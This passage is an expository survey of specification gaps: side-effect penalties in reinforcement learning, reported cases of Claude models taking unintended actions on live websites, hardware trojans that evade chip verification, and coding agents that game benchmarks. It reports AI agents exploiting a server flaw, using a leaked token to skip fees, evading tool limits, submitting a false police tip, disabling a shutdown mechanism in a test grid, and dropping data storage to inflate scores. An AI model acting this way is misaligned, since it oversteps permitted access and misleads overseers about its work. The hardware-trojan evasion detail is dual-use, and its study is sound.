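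### Penalising side effects without listing them

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, have tried to discourage side effects without listing them. A reward for carrying a box across a room gives the agent no reason to avoid a vase in its path. The designer could subtract points for a broken vase, but would have to do the same for every other object. Around 2018, researchers began to test penalties based on a general measure of how much an agent's actions affect its surroundings.

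Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, measured how many situations an agent's actions put out of reach. The penalty for being in state s is proportional to

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

where the sum runs over every state x in the set S of all possible states. The baseline b is a state for comparison, such as the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is 0 if the agent can never get there, and in the simplest version 1 if it can. The formula adds up the losses in reachability and ignores the gains.

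A standard test takes place on a small grid where a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can push the box but not pull it. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays forever. A slightly longer route leaves the box where the agent can push it back. The reward depends only on reaching the goal quickly, so an ordinary agent takes the shortest route. If the grid has 100 possible arrangements of agent and box, and cornering the box makes 80 of them unreachable, the simplest version of d is 0.8 for the short route and 0 for the long one. A large enough penalty makes the agent take the long route.

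Counting the lost states has an advantage over only checking whether the agent can return to where it started. If the task requires one irreversible step, such as breaking an egg, the agent can no longer return, so that check adds no penalty for further damage.

The choice of baseline can give the agent bad incentives, however. If b is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop changes that people make. In one grid, a person is about to eat sushi from a conveyor belt, and the agent may remove the sushi to keep things as they were. If b is the state that would have resulted had the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own good work. In another grid, it earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the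 reward.

A stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. This removes the reason to put the vase back, but it can miss delayed damage. If an agent leaves a door open and the wind will later knock over a vase, then once the door is open, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by going back to close the door.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measured changes in what the agent could achieve. They gave it a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each action a in state s:

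(λ/Z) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the amount of auxiliary reward i that the agent could collect in future if it took action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Z normalizes its scale. The auxiliary goals need not describe anything people care about, and randomly generated ones worked in the experiments. Cornering the box changes how well the agent could pursue many goals, so it incurs a penalty even though none of the goals was designed to protect the box.

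The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. In one test grid, a mechanism shuts the agent down before it reaches its goal unless the agent disables it first. Disabling it greatly increases what the agent could achieve later. An agent with the full penalty left the mechanism alone, while one penalized only for losses disabled it. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tried the method in SafeLife, a larger game with moving patterns that an agent can easily destroy. A single randomly generated auxiliary goal was enough to reduce the damage.

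Both methods have known failures. Relative reachability adds up a term for every possible state, which is impossible in any realistic environment, and its result depends on how the designer divides the world into states. This is Fodor's fridgeon problem again, because a designer who distinguishes a thousand positions of the curtains and only two conditions of the vase gives the curtains more weight. Attainable utility preservation compares each action with doing nothing, which is a poor standard for an agent steering a car. Stuart Armstrong described a loophole in which the agent builds a second agent to do the task and restricts its own abilities, so that its own attainable rewards hardly change while the second agent can do any amount of damage.

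More recent proposals use similar measures as one part of a larger design. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping its off switch usable, being truthful, keeping its impact low, and doing the task. The low-impact objective uses a version of attainable utility preservation for agents that are uncertain about their surroundings. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) measures what people can achieve instead of what the agent can, and has the agent try to increase it. This could address Armstrong's loophole, because the measure would fall if a second agent took away people's options, no matter who had built that agent. Both proposals still depend on a model of the world that represents whatever the agent might harm.

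### Agents on real websites

By 2026, AI agents were acting on live websites, where no one has a full model of what an action might affect. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on other people's websites.

In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". On July 18, the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide that had a form for sending tips to the police. It wrote that it might have information and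 that it recalled seeing somebody near the scene who matched the description, though the page contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

The prohibitions were a list of frame axioms with one missing. The ban on destructive submissions arguably covered a false tip, which could waste investigators' time or mislead a grieving family, but applying the word "destructive" required the model to judge the consequences. Anthropic believes Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. The website marked the tip as spam, and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it never reached the police. Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, and the police department called the delay "unacceptable".

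Other cases did not result from a missing prohibition. Fortune mentions a model that submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool it needed on a university's website. It found a script on the server that would return any file, used the script to copy the script's own code, and exploited a flaw in that code to run commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Models also used link-shortening services to get around limits in their tool for fetching web pages.

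In these cases the model worked around a restriction. Anthropic calls this "persistence". A check of the final answer would not have caught it, because data from the state database is the same whether or not the user has paid. To reject such a run, a verifier needs a record of how the model got the data and a rule about which methods are acceptable.

It is hard to judge how common such actions are because Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and considers these actions much less severe than those in its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), where models broke into real systems after being wrongly told that they were in a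 simulation.

Anthropic has since built software that blocks unintended actions, and Bot Mutiny reports that it stopped every described case in testing. The company already knew about those cases, so the result is weak evidence that the software will stop a new one. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring is reliable. Like the frame rule, this restriction protects everything outside the permitted area without listing it, but it also prevents Anthropic from testing Claude on tasks that need the live web.

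## Hardware trojans that pass functional verification and chip testing

A chip can pass every check of its required functions and still contain a circuit that its specification does not call for. A hardware trojan is a malicious addition or change to a chip that usually stays inactive in normal use and testing. Most trojans have a trigger, which responds to a rare condition, and a payload, which then does the damage. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014), in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, describe an early example that King and colleagues built into a processor. The trigger was a particular network packet, and the payload gave the sender complete control of the system.

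### From design to finished chip

*A2* (Yang, Hicks et al., 2016) outlines how a company turns a design into a chip. Engineers first describe the chip's behaviour in a hardware description language, often adding blocks bought from other companies. They simulate this description and may also formally prove some of its properties. Software then translates it into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections, and an equivalence checker can prove that the netlist computes the same functions as the description. More software positions the gates and draws the wires, producing a layout file of geometric shapes. Engineers check that the layout contains the same circuit as the netlist, that signals arrive on time, and that the factory, called a foundry, can produce the shapes. The foundry then makes the chips, and a tester checks them for manufacturing faults, such as a wire stuck at 0.

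Several of these checks compare one version of the design with the previous one. If somebody put a trojan into the original description, the equivalence checker will pass a netlist that contains the same trojan, because the two match.

A trojan added at the foundry escapes all these checks because engineers run them on design files. Only the tests on the finished chip could reveal it, and engineers design those tests to find accidental defects. As Becker and colleagues explain, they choose test inputs that exercise as many of the design's gates as possible. The trojan's gates are not in the design, so nobody chooses inputs to exercise them.

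Most chip companies have to trust a foundry because they cannot afford their own. In 2016, Yang and colleagues cited a forecast that a factory for the smallest transistors would cost $20 billion by 2020.

### Why random tests miss a rare trigger

Suppose a trojan activates only when one particular 64-bit number appears on the chip's input wires. There are 2^64 possible numbers, or about 1.84 × 10^19. A tester who tries a billion random numbers a second will need about 585 years on average to hit the right one. Trying the numbers in order, without repeats, halves the average to about 292 years. If the trigger is two particular numbers in a row, random testing takes about 10^22 years on average.

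Testers often find accidental bugs much faster than this, because they know where such bugs tend to occur, for instance at the largest and smallest permitted values. But an attacker can choose a trigger far from those values.

A formal proof covers every input, however rare. If a multiplier's specification gives the correct product for every pair of numbers, the proof will fail if a trojan makes even one product wrong. But formal verification detects only trojans that violate the specification, and few large chips have a specification that defines every output in every state.

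### States the specification leaves open

Engineers usually specify a large chip by listing what it must do, such as return the data last written to an address and reach a known state after a reset. A trojan can leave all of these functions intact and add another.

A hardware trojan is easiest to add where the specification permits any behavior. Suppose part of a chip receives a digit over four wires and shows it on a display. The wires can carry 16 patterns, but there are only ten digits. Engineers call the other six patterns "don't cares", and design software gives them whichever outputs require the fewest gates. One of these six patterns could trigger a trojan that sends a secret from elsewhere in the chip to the display. The circuit satisfies the specification with or without the trojan, as in the refinement paradox.

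The designer could require a blank display for the six unused patterns. This would take a few more gates, but a proof would then exclude this trojan. Doing this for a whole processor is much harder, because the designer would have to find every unused instruction code and every combination of internal states that should never occur. *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* (2021) addresses this kind of trigger.

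### The search for unused circuits

Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues tried to find trojans without a fuller specification in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (2010). They reasoned that an attacker has to keep a trojan inactive during design tests, so any circuit that the tests never use is suspicious. Their method, unused circuit identification (UCI), compares pairs of signals s and t where t depends on s. If t equals s in every test, a plain wire could have replaced the circuit between them without changing any test result, so UCI flags that circuit.

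For example, a trojan might pass s along unchanged until a secret number appears, and then set t to 1. If no test includes that number, t always equals s during testing, and UCI flags the trojan. Hicks and colleagues' system then disables the flagged circuit and emulates its function in software while the computer runs, so a false alarm need not make the chip useless.

A year later, Sturton, Hicks and colleagues showed in *Defeating UCI* how to evade this method, which two of the four researchers, Hicks and King, had helped to develop. The team wrote a program that checked every circuit of up to three gates with two trigger inputs and one or two ordinary inputs. It kept those that behaved normally without the trigger, could behave differently with it, and escaped UCI. In these circuits, every pair of connected signals differs in at least one ordinary test, so no part looks unused. The circuits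 escaped even under the assumption that the tests covered every input except the trigger.

They then built a backdoor based on one of these circuits into Leon3, an open-source processor. An ordinary program running under Linux could execute a secret sequence of instructions and enter supervisor mode, which is normally reserved for the operating system.

Sturton and colleagues doubted that there was an easy fix. Any method that defines correct behaviour only by test cases has no information about other inputs. They pointed out that one cannot classify even a single AND gate as benign or malicious without knowing its purpose. In place of the missing specification, UCI used a guess about how attackers behave, and attackers could change their behaviour.

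### Thompson's compiler

UCI examines the design, but a clean design can still produce a malicious chip. Programmers had known of the equivalent problem in software since 1984, when Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described it in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He asked how far one should trust a statement that a program contains no Trojan horses.

Thompson changed a C compiler to recognise the source code of the Unix login program and compile it with a backdoor. (LeFebvre (1985), in *Trojan horses*, quotes the passage.) Anyone reading the login program's source would find nothing wrong, but someone reading the compiler's source might notice the change. Thompson therefore added a second change, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes whenever it compiled itself. After compiling this version once, an attacker can delete both changes from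 the source. The compiler's clean source then still produces a malicious compiler, which produces a malicious login program.

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people who run untrusted code. In the same passage, reproduced in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015), he added that such bugs become harder to detect at lower levels, such as microcode, the instructions built into a processor. A proof about a chip design relies on the design software and the foundry, just as a proof about source code relies on the compiler.

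### Trojans in the doping of transistors

Becker and colleagues designed trojans that a foundry could insert without adding gates or wires. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to the silicon in a transistor, and the type of dopant determines how each region conducts. Changing the dopant in a few places can make a gate output the same value whatever its input. The wires and transistor shapes stay the same, so ordinary microscope images match the layout file.

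They first applied this to a random number generator derived from the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator encrypts a changing 128-bit number with a secret 128-bit key and outputs the result. The trojan fixes the whole key and most of the changing number at values the attacker knows. If 32 bits still vary, each output has only 2^32 possible values, and a computer testing a billion a second can try them all in about four seconds.

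The encryption still makes the outputs look random. A version with 32 varying bits passed the statistical tests of NIST, the American standards institute. Those tests check for patterns in the output, but they do not measure whether it is unpredictable to someone who knows how the chip works, as a cryptographic key must be.

The generator also tests itself whenever it starts, by processing a known sequence of bits and comparing a 32-bit checksum of the results with a stored value. An accidental fault has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of producing the right checksum, but an attacker can simulate the circuit beforehand and pick fixed values that produce it. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) addresses this weakness of built-in self-tests. Intel had left out the usual access points for testing this circuit because they could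 have helped an attacker. Becker and colleagues therefore argue that a trojan that passes the self-test will pass all functional testing.

Their second trojan leaves every output unchanged but makes part of an encryption circuit use more power for certain data, in a pattern the attacker knows. In noise-free simulations, someone who knew the pattern could recover the secret key, while the common power-analysis attacks they tried worked no better than on the clean circuit. The trojan needs no trigger because it can stay active all the time without anyone noticing. A circuit without a trojan can also leak data through its power consumption by accident, but this leak is deliberate, and only the attacker can easily use it.

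Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that some electron microscope methods can show dopant changes, though they expect uniform images of a whole chip to be costly and difficult. Yang and colleagues point out that dopant trojans can only alter existing circuits, so it is hard to give them an elaborate trigger, and functional tests are more likely to set them off.

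### An analog trigger

Yang and colleagues wanted a trojan that was tiny and hard to set off. A digital trigger can activate after counting enough rare events, but theirs needed 91 cells, the standard building blocks of a chip. Their alternative, A2, needs as little as one extra gate. It collects a little electric charge each time a chosen wire switches between 0 and 1. The charge leaks away if the wire switches rarely, but many switches in quick succession build it up to a threshold that activates the payload. The payload changes the bit that records whether the processor is running an ordinary program or the operating system, which gives the attacker's program full privileges.

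Digital simulation represents each wire as a 0 or a 1, so it does not capture stored charge. Hicks told Communications of the ACM that defence tools look for ones and zeros, but "an attack doesn't have to play by the digital rules".

The group had a foundry make the malicious chip, which was based on an open-source processor, OR1200. They assumed the attacker could not enlarge the chip or move any of its parts, so they put the trojan in empty space, where it took up less than 0.08% of the chip's area. The attack worked on all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 degrees Celsius. Five ordinary benchmark programs did not trigger the trojan at any of these temperatures.

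Five programs are a small sample, and the processor was fairly simple. The researchers had also used simulation to find a wire that ordinary software rarely switches. The result shows that an attacker can find such a wire, but some ordinary program could still activate the trojan.

Since then, other researchers have designed defences specifically against A2. *T-TER* (2019) proposes laying out the wires so that tampering with them leaves evidence.

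### Adding properties to the check

Defenders can specify some of the properties that functional checks leave out, such as limits on information flow. Designers can label a key as secret and an output as public, then prove that the key influences the output only through permitted operations such as encryption. This is noninterference applied to hardware. If the design contained a trojan that copied the key to that output, the proof would fail, however rare the trigger. But the proof does not rule out a payload that only shuts the chip down, since no secret leaves the chip. It would also miss Becker and colleagues' power trojan, because the foundry adds it later and power consumption is not a labelled output.

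Measurements on finished chips can detect trojans inserted at the foundry. Testers record the power consumption or signal delays of a "golden chip", one known to be clean, and reject chips that differ too much from it. This adds a requirement that each chip physically match the golden one, within the accuracy of the measurement. Manufacturing variation makes even clean chips differ slightly, so a small trojan can go unnoticed. According to Becker and colleagues, the method typically finds a trojan only if it is no more than three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the whole circuit. In a design with a million gates, that means a trojan of at least 100 to 1,000 gates.

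A2 is far below this limit. Simulations put the power use of its trigger at no more than half a microwatt, while the measurements of the whole processor varied by up to three microwatts in either direction. The trigger delayed the wire it was attached to by about 1.2 picoseconds, or 0.03% of a clock cycle. (Yang and colleagues print 0.33%, which is a slip.)

Designers can also build circuits into the chip that detect changes made during manufacturing. Becker and colleagues point out that the foundry makes these circuits too and can tamper with them.

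The method also needs a golden chip that has been shown to be clean. The standard check is to photograph a chip layer by layer and compare the images with the layout, but taking the photographs destroys the chip.

### Checking a chip with an electron microscope

Photographing a chip makes it possible to check that every cell looks like the one the layout file specifies. The trojan does not have to be triggered, because it is visible whether or not it is active. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well this works on four real chips from successive generations of manufacturing technology. Generations are named after a feature size in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones.

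The researchers could not put trojans into the finished chips, so the red team instead changed ten cells in each chip's layout file so that the file no longer matched the chip. Four of the changes simulated adding a cell in empty space, and six simulated replacing a cell with another type. The blue team, which did not know where the changes were, removed the silicon from the back of each chip, took thousands of electron microscope images, and used software to compare each cell with a reference image of its supposed type.

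| Generation | Cells examined | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for a person to check by hand. Imaging took 23 to 53 hours per chip, and running the software took another two to five.

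All three misses were on the newest chip. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* suggests that better images, a clean room and machine learning could prevent such misses. Dorschel and colleagues reexamined the same images to find out whether the microscope had caused the misses. They compared the positions of the vias, small vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and combined the images of up to 50 copies of each type of cell to remove noise.

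Their method found all six replaced cells on every chip. It reduced false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip and from 136 to 30 on the 90 nm chip. False alarms rose from 11 to 16 on the 40 nm chip, and from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip because the software misclassified bright specks in the images as vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods together.

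But the red team had chosen its changes at random, which an attacker would not do. In the 28 nm generation, Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells with different functions and identical via patterns. The 90 nm and 40 nm generations had one such pair each, and the 65 nm generation had pairs with nearly identical patterns. In most of these pairs, one cell outputs the opposite of the other, as with an inverter, which flips its input bit, and a buffer, which passes it along unchanged. Sharper images of the same kind would not distinguish the identical pairs, so image quality is only part of the problem.

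Dorschel and colleagues designed two trojans for Ibex, another open-source processor, to show what an attacker could do with such pairs. Replacing three cells in the 65 nm version, or two in the 28 nm version, made the processor treat every program as if it had the highest privileges. They did not have these chips made. Because the trojans have no trigger, a tester could easily find them by running an ordinary program that attempts a forbidden operation and checking that the processor refuses it. A test suite that tried only permitted operations would miss them. The researchers say a version with a trigger would need many more replacements.

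The designer can defend against these replacements by not using any cell that has a lookalike with a different function. An attacker could still insert such a cell, but it would no longer resemble the one it replaced. Excluding the nine cell types involved in the 28 nm generation increased the area of the test design by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. Dorschel and colleagues also want the companies that design the cells to give each type a unique via pattern.

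Even perfect images cover only the chips photographed. If an attacker changed the masks, which the foundry uses as templates for every chip, photographing one chip is enough to reveal the change. If an attacker instead swapped chips during transport and one in 100 is malicious, a buyer who photographs five will miss all the malicious ones about 95% of the time.

### Machine learning and AI-written designs

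Researchers have used machine learning to look for trojans in both finished chips and designs. Dorschel and colleagues describe several systems that learn to recognise cells in microscope images. One of them, by Vashistha and colleagues, puts specially protected cells into the chip as training examples, so it does not need a golden chip. *Third-Party Hardware IP Assurance against Trojans through Supervised Learning and Post-processing* (2021) uses a trained classifier to look for trojans in blocks bought from other companies. Attackers can use the same techniques. Dorschel and colleagues cite ATTRITION, a 2022 system that uses reinforcement learning against trojan detection methods. A detection rate measured on known trojans may therefore be a poor predictor of how well a detector finds trojans optimised against it, as UCI's developers found.

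If an AI model writes the hardware description itself, imaging cannot find a trojan in what it wrote. Puschner and colleagues and Dorschel and colleagues both assume that the original design is clean, and they check only whether the chip matches it. An unwanted circuit in the design would appear in the layout file and in the chip, and the two would agree. Finding it takes a specification that excludes it, or a reviewer who notices it. (Researchers also study backdoors in trained AI models, which respond to triggers in a similar way.)

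### Evidence from outside the laboratory

There is very little publicly confirmed evidence of hardware trojans in real products. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, raised concerns in 2005 about the military's reliance on chips made abroad. In 2014, Becker and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice. Researchers created all the trojans described above, and A2 is the only foundry attack among them to have been built into a physical chip.

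There is better evidence that bad chips can reach sensitive equipment. Becker and colleagues mention VisionTech, a chip broker charged in 2010 with selling counterfeits, many of them destined for systems such as high-speed train brakes and fighter jet radar. Counterfeits are usually inferior or relabelled parts, so the case shows that the supply chain was open to attackers, but not that any had used it to plant a trojan.

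The lack of reports is only weak evidence that trojans are rare, because few people have the means to find one. The inspection method Puschner and colleagues used destroys the chip, takes more than a day of microscope and computer time, and requires the layout file, which a company that only buys chips does not normally have.

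## Tests and scores: qualities traded away without notice

A hardware trojan requires an attacker, but an artifact can lose a valuable property without one. If a generator searches for the highest-scoring candidate, and a property outside the specification lowers the score, the search tends to select candidates without that property.

### Six times faster until the power fails

Suppose a database takes 6 ms to handle each write: 1 ms to compute and 5 ms to make the change permanent. As Mukherjee (2026) describes in *Every fast write moves work somewhere else*, a database can report success as soon as the data is in memory, or it can wait until a disk has saved it. The specification requires a read to return the last value written, and the score is the number of writes per second. The tests write some values and read them back.

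If a programmer removes the step that makes each write permanent, a write takes 1 ms and the database is six times faster. Every test still passes, because the values are in memory when the tests read them and no test includes a power cut, which would erase them.

Legitimate improvements can't easily match this score. Eliminating all the computing time would still leave 5 ms per write, a speed-up of only 1.2. Letting ten writes share one trip to the disk would reduce the average to 1.5 ms, making the database four times faster without losing permanence. That is good engineering, but it scores lower than the version that gives up permanence.

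The risk of losing an untested property grows with the number of candidates. Suppose 1% of the passing programs that a coding agent writes drop permanence, and that these are always the fastest. Taking the first program that passes gives a 1% chance of getting one. Generating 100 passing programs and keeping the fastest raises the chance to 63% (1 − 0.99^100), and with 500 it is over 99%, even though the tests are the same. Properties that don't reduce speed, such as clear variable names, are safer because selecting for speed doesn't favor programs that lack them.

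*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term reward hacking when a search selects a program because something its users would reject improves its score. For example, an agent might remove the locks that keep simultaneous operations from interfering with each other. The program scores better because it runs faster, and the tests never try the operations that would collide. The term does not cover a rare bug that slips past the tests without improving the score.

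### A key-value store that did not store its values

In autumn 2026, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a conference about a similar case, in which an agent had made a database six times faster by no longer storing data (Lorica, *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, 2026). The original account is in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026). The Berkeley group had built Jitskit, a system in which AI agents repeatedly write, test and revise a key-value store. A key-value store is a simple database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request.

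After about 12 rounds without progress, the store's speed on a standard benchmark, YCSB, jumped roughly sixfold. A surprised reviewer read the code and found a random number generator in the part that handles reads. YCSB computes each value from the key and a small seed. The agent's program saved only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on each read. The recomputed values matched what the benchmark had written, so the tests passed.

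Storing seeds saved a lot of time because memory is much faster than disk. In the group's main YCSB experiments, 250 million values of 100 bytes each take up 25 GB, while the same number of seeds takes up 4 GB, so only the seeds fit in an 8 GB memory budget. But the store could not have held a customer's address or anything else that the benchmark's formula does not produce, which is a more basic failure than losing data in a power cut.

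Krentsel and colleagues blame the requirements, which did not state that the store must keep whatever values its clients supply, and the benchmark, whose values were predictable. The first diagnosis is debatable, because a sample specification in Liu and colleagues' paper requires a read to return the last value written. If that requirement covers every possible value, the store must actually keep the data, since 16 bytes can distinguish only 2^128 of the 2^800 possible 100-byte values. An attempt to prove the store correct for all values would have failed, but the tests tried only values that the formula could produce.

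The same sample specification requires that if one of a thread's operations survives a crash, that thread's earlier operations must survive too. A store that loses everything in a crash meets this requirement, much as an empty list satisfies "in ascending order".

Liu and colleagues found other shortcuts when they ran a commercial coding agent, Claude Code, on the same specifications without Jitskit's safeguards. One program cut values to a fixed length. Another postponed part of its work to a validation phase that the benchmark did not time.

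With the safeguards, Jitskit produced stores that beat the best existing system on all 18 specifications, by a factor of up to 4.6. These stores passed every test, including ones added along the way, but Liu and colleagues still found defects. None of the stores reclaims the space taken up by old data, and the 30-second benchmark was too short for that data to fill the available space. Several stores eventually reach a fixed limit and shut down. One discards a write if it cannot find a free position within 64 attempts, which a comment in its code describes as extremely rare. FASTER, one of the existing systems in the comparison, reclaims space continuously. Some of the speed advantage may therefore come from skipping work that a real database has to do, though the experiments do not measure how much.

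### Proved correct and tuned to the benchmark

A proof of correctness does not stop a program from trading away other qualities for speed on a benchmark. GenDB-V is an AI-generated database engine whose developers report that it is fully verified and 22 to 61 times faster than two leading engines, Umbra and DuckDB. Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) explains why ordinary query processing could not achieve this. The 22 queries of the TPC-H benchmark read about 15 GB of data at the size considered. The test machine's memory delivers 54 GB per second, so reading the data takes about 280 ms. Umbra already finishes in 540 ms, so an engine that reads the same data could be at most about twice as fast.

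GenDB-V's agents gained most of the extra speed by preparing a special data structure for almost every query while loading the data. One of these is a list of suppliers already sorted by account balance, which makes one query trivial. A second version of the engine omits these structures but relies on patterns in the benchmark's artificial data. Customer number k is always in row k − 1, so the program can find a customer by subtraction instead of searching.

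The program checks its built-in assumptions about the data, so its answers can be correct and its proof valid. But its speed suffers on queries and data outside the benchmark. The proof does not cover speed, and the benchmark measures speed only on 22 known queries.

The proof does protect the property it covers. Agents have repeatedly rewritten lean-zip, the verified compression library, to make it faster, and each new version had to satisfy the theorem that decompression restores the original data. According to Lorica's *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards* (2026), lean-zip compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version in Rust. It also used more memory, which the theorem does not limit.

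### Working code and secure code

Security is the best-studied quality that ordinary tests leave out. Checking a file name for an attack takes little time, so security rarely slows a program down. But if only working features count toward the score, a programmer or a model can omit the check without losing points.

In *DUALGAUGE* (2025), Patir, Guo and colleagues measured function and security on the same programs. They wrote 307 tasks in plain English, each with one set of tests for the requested behaviour and another for resistance to attacks, and gave them to ten models and three coding agents. A program had to pass every test in a set to count. The results for Python include:

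| System | Works (%) | Secure (%) | Both (%) | Secure share of working programs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 31.3 | 23.4 | 8.7 | 28 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 38.6 | 34.5 | 14.8 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.3 | 20.2 | 8.4 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.9 | 24.0 | 10.2 | 30 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 46.7 | 50.7 | 24.3 | 52 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.4 | 27.3 | 29.6 | 9.5 | 35 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 21.7 | 19.4 | 4.9 | 23 |

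The last column divides the "both" figure by the "works" figure, which gives the share of working programs that were also secure. For GPT-5 that share is 38%, only slightly above the 34.5% for all its programs. For Codex it is 52%, compared with 50.7% for all its programs. Passing the functional tests was therefore almost no evidence that a program was secure.

The absolute numbers are less informative, because the tasks did not specify function names or output formats. Of the 15 functional failures that the researchers examined, 14 came from output of the wrong shape, not from a faulty computation. A developer who supplied an interface would probably see far more working programs. The security failures were more troubling. In nine of ten cases involving hostile input, the program contained a defence, such as a list of forbidden characters, but it did not stop the attack.

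Output tests cannot detect some of these flaws. In one example, two programs receive a malicious file path and both return nothing. One rejects the path immediately, while the other tries to open the file and returns nothing only because the attempt fails. Patir and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-5 nano, judge a record of what each program did. Its verdicts agreed well with human ones overall, but less well on a few types of attack with only five or six examples.

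### Attacks on programs that pass their tests

In *When Talk Isn't Code*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write network software and then attacked the programs. In one task, the program had to reassemble messages that arrive in fragments. It should discard a message whose fragments overlap, because attackers can use overlaps to make different computers read the same message differently.

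Three of these programs, all by the model Kimi-2.6, passed every public test, yet 22 of the 25 attacks on them that gave a clear result succeeded. The programs sorted the fragments and joined them without checking for overlaps, although the instructions listed the overlap rule. The public tests contained only legitimate messages. When the same model also received a full security specification, only 2 of 27 attacks succeeded. But Kimi-2.6 was an extreme case. The median model's reassembly programs resisted every attack when the model was given the public tests but no full security specification.

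A weakness in DNS resolvers, the programs that look up internet addresses, was far more widespread. Resolvers should guard against forged replies. One defence is to send each name in a random mix of capital and small letters and reject any reply that does not repeat that mix. When Li and colleagues asked the models beforehand which checks a resolver needs, 13 of the 14 models that could write one mentioned this defence. The security specification did not include it, and none of the 42 resolvers that the models wrote from the specification had it.

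This experiment also gives some evidence that newer models are safer. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-3 each lost to 11% of the DNS attacks, compared with 23% for the older Kimi-2.6. Since there were nine attacks, 11% means that these three models implemented every check in the specification and failed only on the defence it omitted. The trend did not always hold, as Claude Sonnet 5 lost to 22% of the attacks and the older Claude Haiku 4.5 to 15%.

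Patir and colleagues also found mixed results. The share of working programs that were secure rose from 28% for GPT-4.1 to 38% for GPT-5 and 52% for Codex with GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 in a different agent, OpenHands, reached only 35%, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model's generation. In tests of 42 model configurations, neither larger models nor extended reasoning reliably raised the rate of programs that both worked and were secure.

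Most of this evidence shows that models leave security out, not that optimisation removes it. Li and colleagues report one possible case of removal. Attacks on web-forwarding programs written by MiniMax-2.5 succeeded 25% of the time when the model had no tests and 42% when it could run functional tests and repair its code. They suggest that repairs aimed at passing the tests introduced new weaknesses. With three programs and four attacks, though, the difference is only two more successful attacks.

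### Patches that pass and patches that maintainers accept

AI developers often measure coding agents on real bug reports and count a patch as correct if the project's tests pass. But benchmarks may run only some of the tests, so a patch counted as correct can still fail the others. Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of such tasks, in which 7.8% of the patches counted as correct failed tests written by the projects' own developers.

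A maintainer may also want documentation, tests for the new code, and a style that fits the rest of the project. In 2025, reviewers examined 15 AI-written patches by hand and estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make each one ready to merge. Patches that passed the human-written tests still needed 26 minutes on average, and none needed less than 15. The original maintainers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on the corresponding changes, so a passing patch could save a good deal of work without being finished. The sample was small, and the times may well be shorter now because coding agents have since improved.

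### Adding the missing quality to the check

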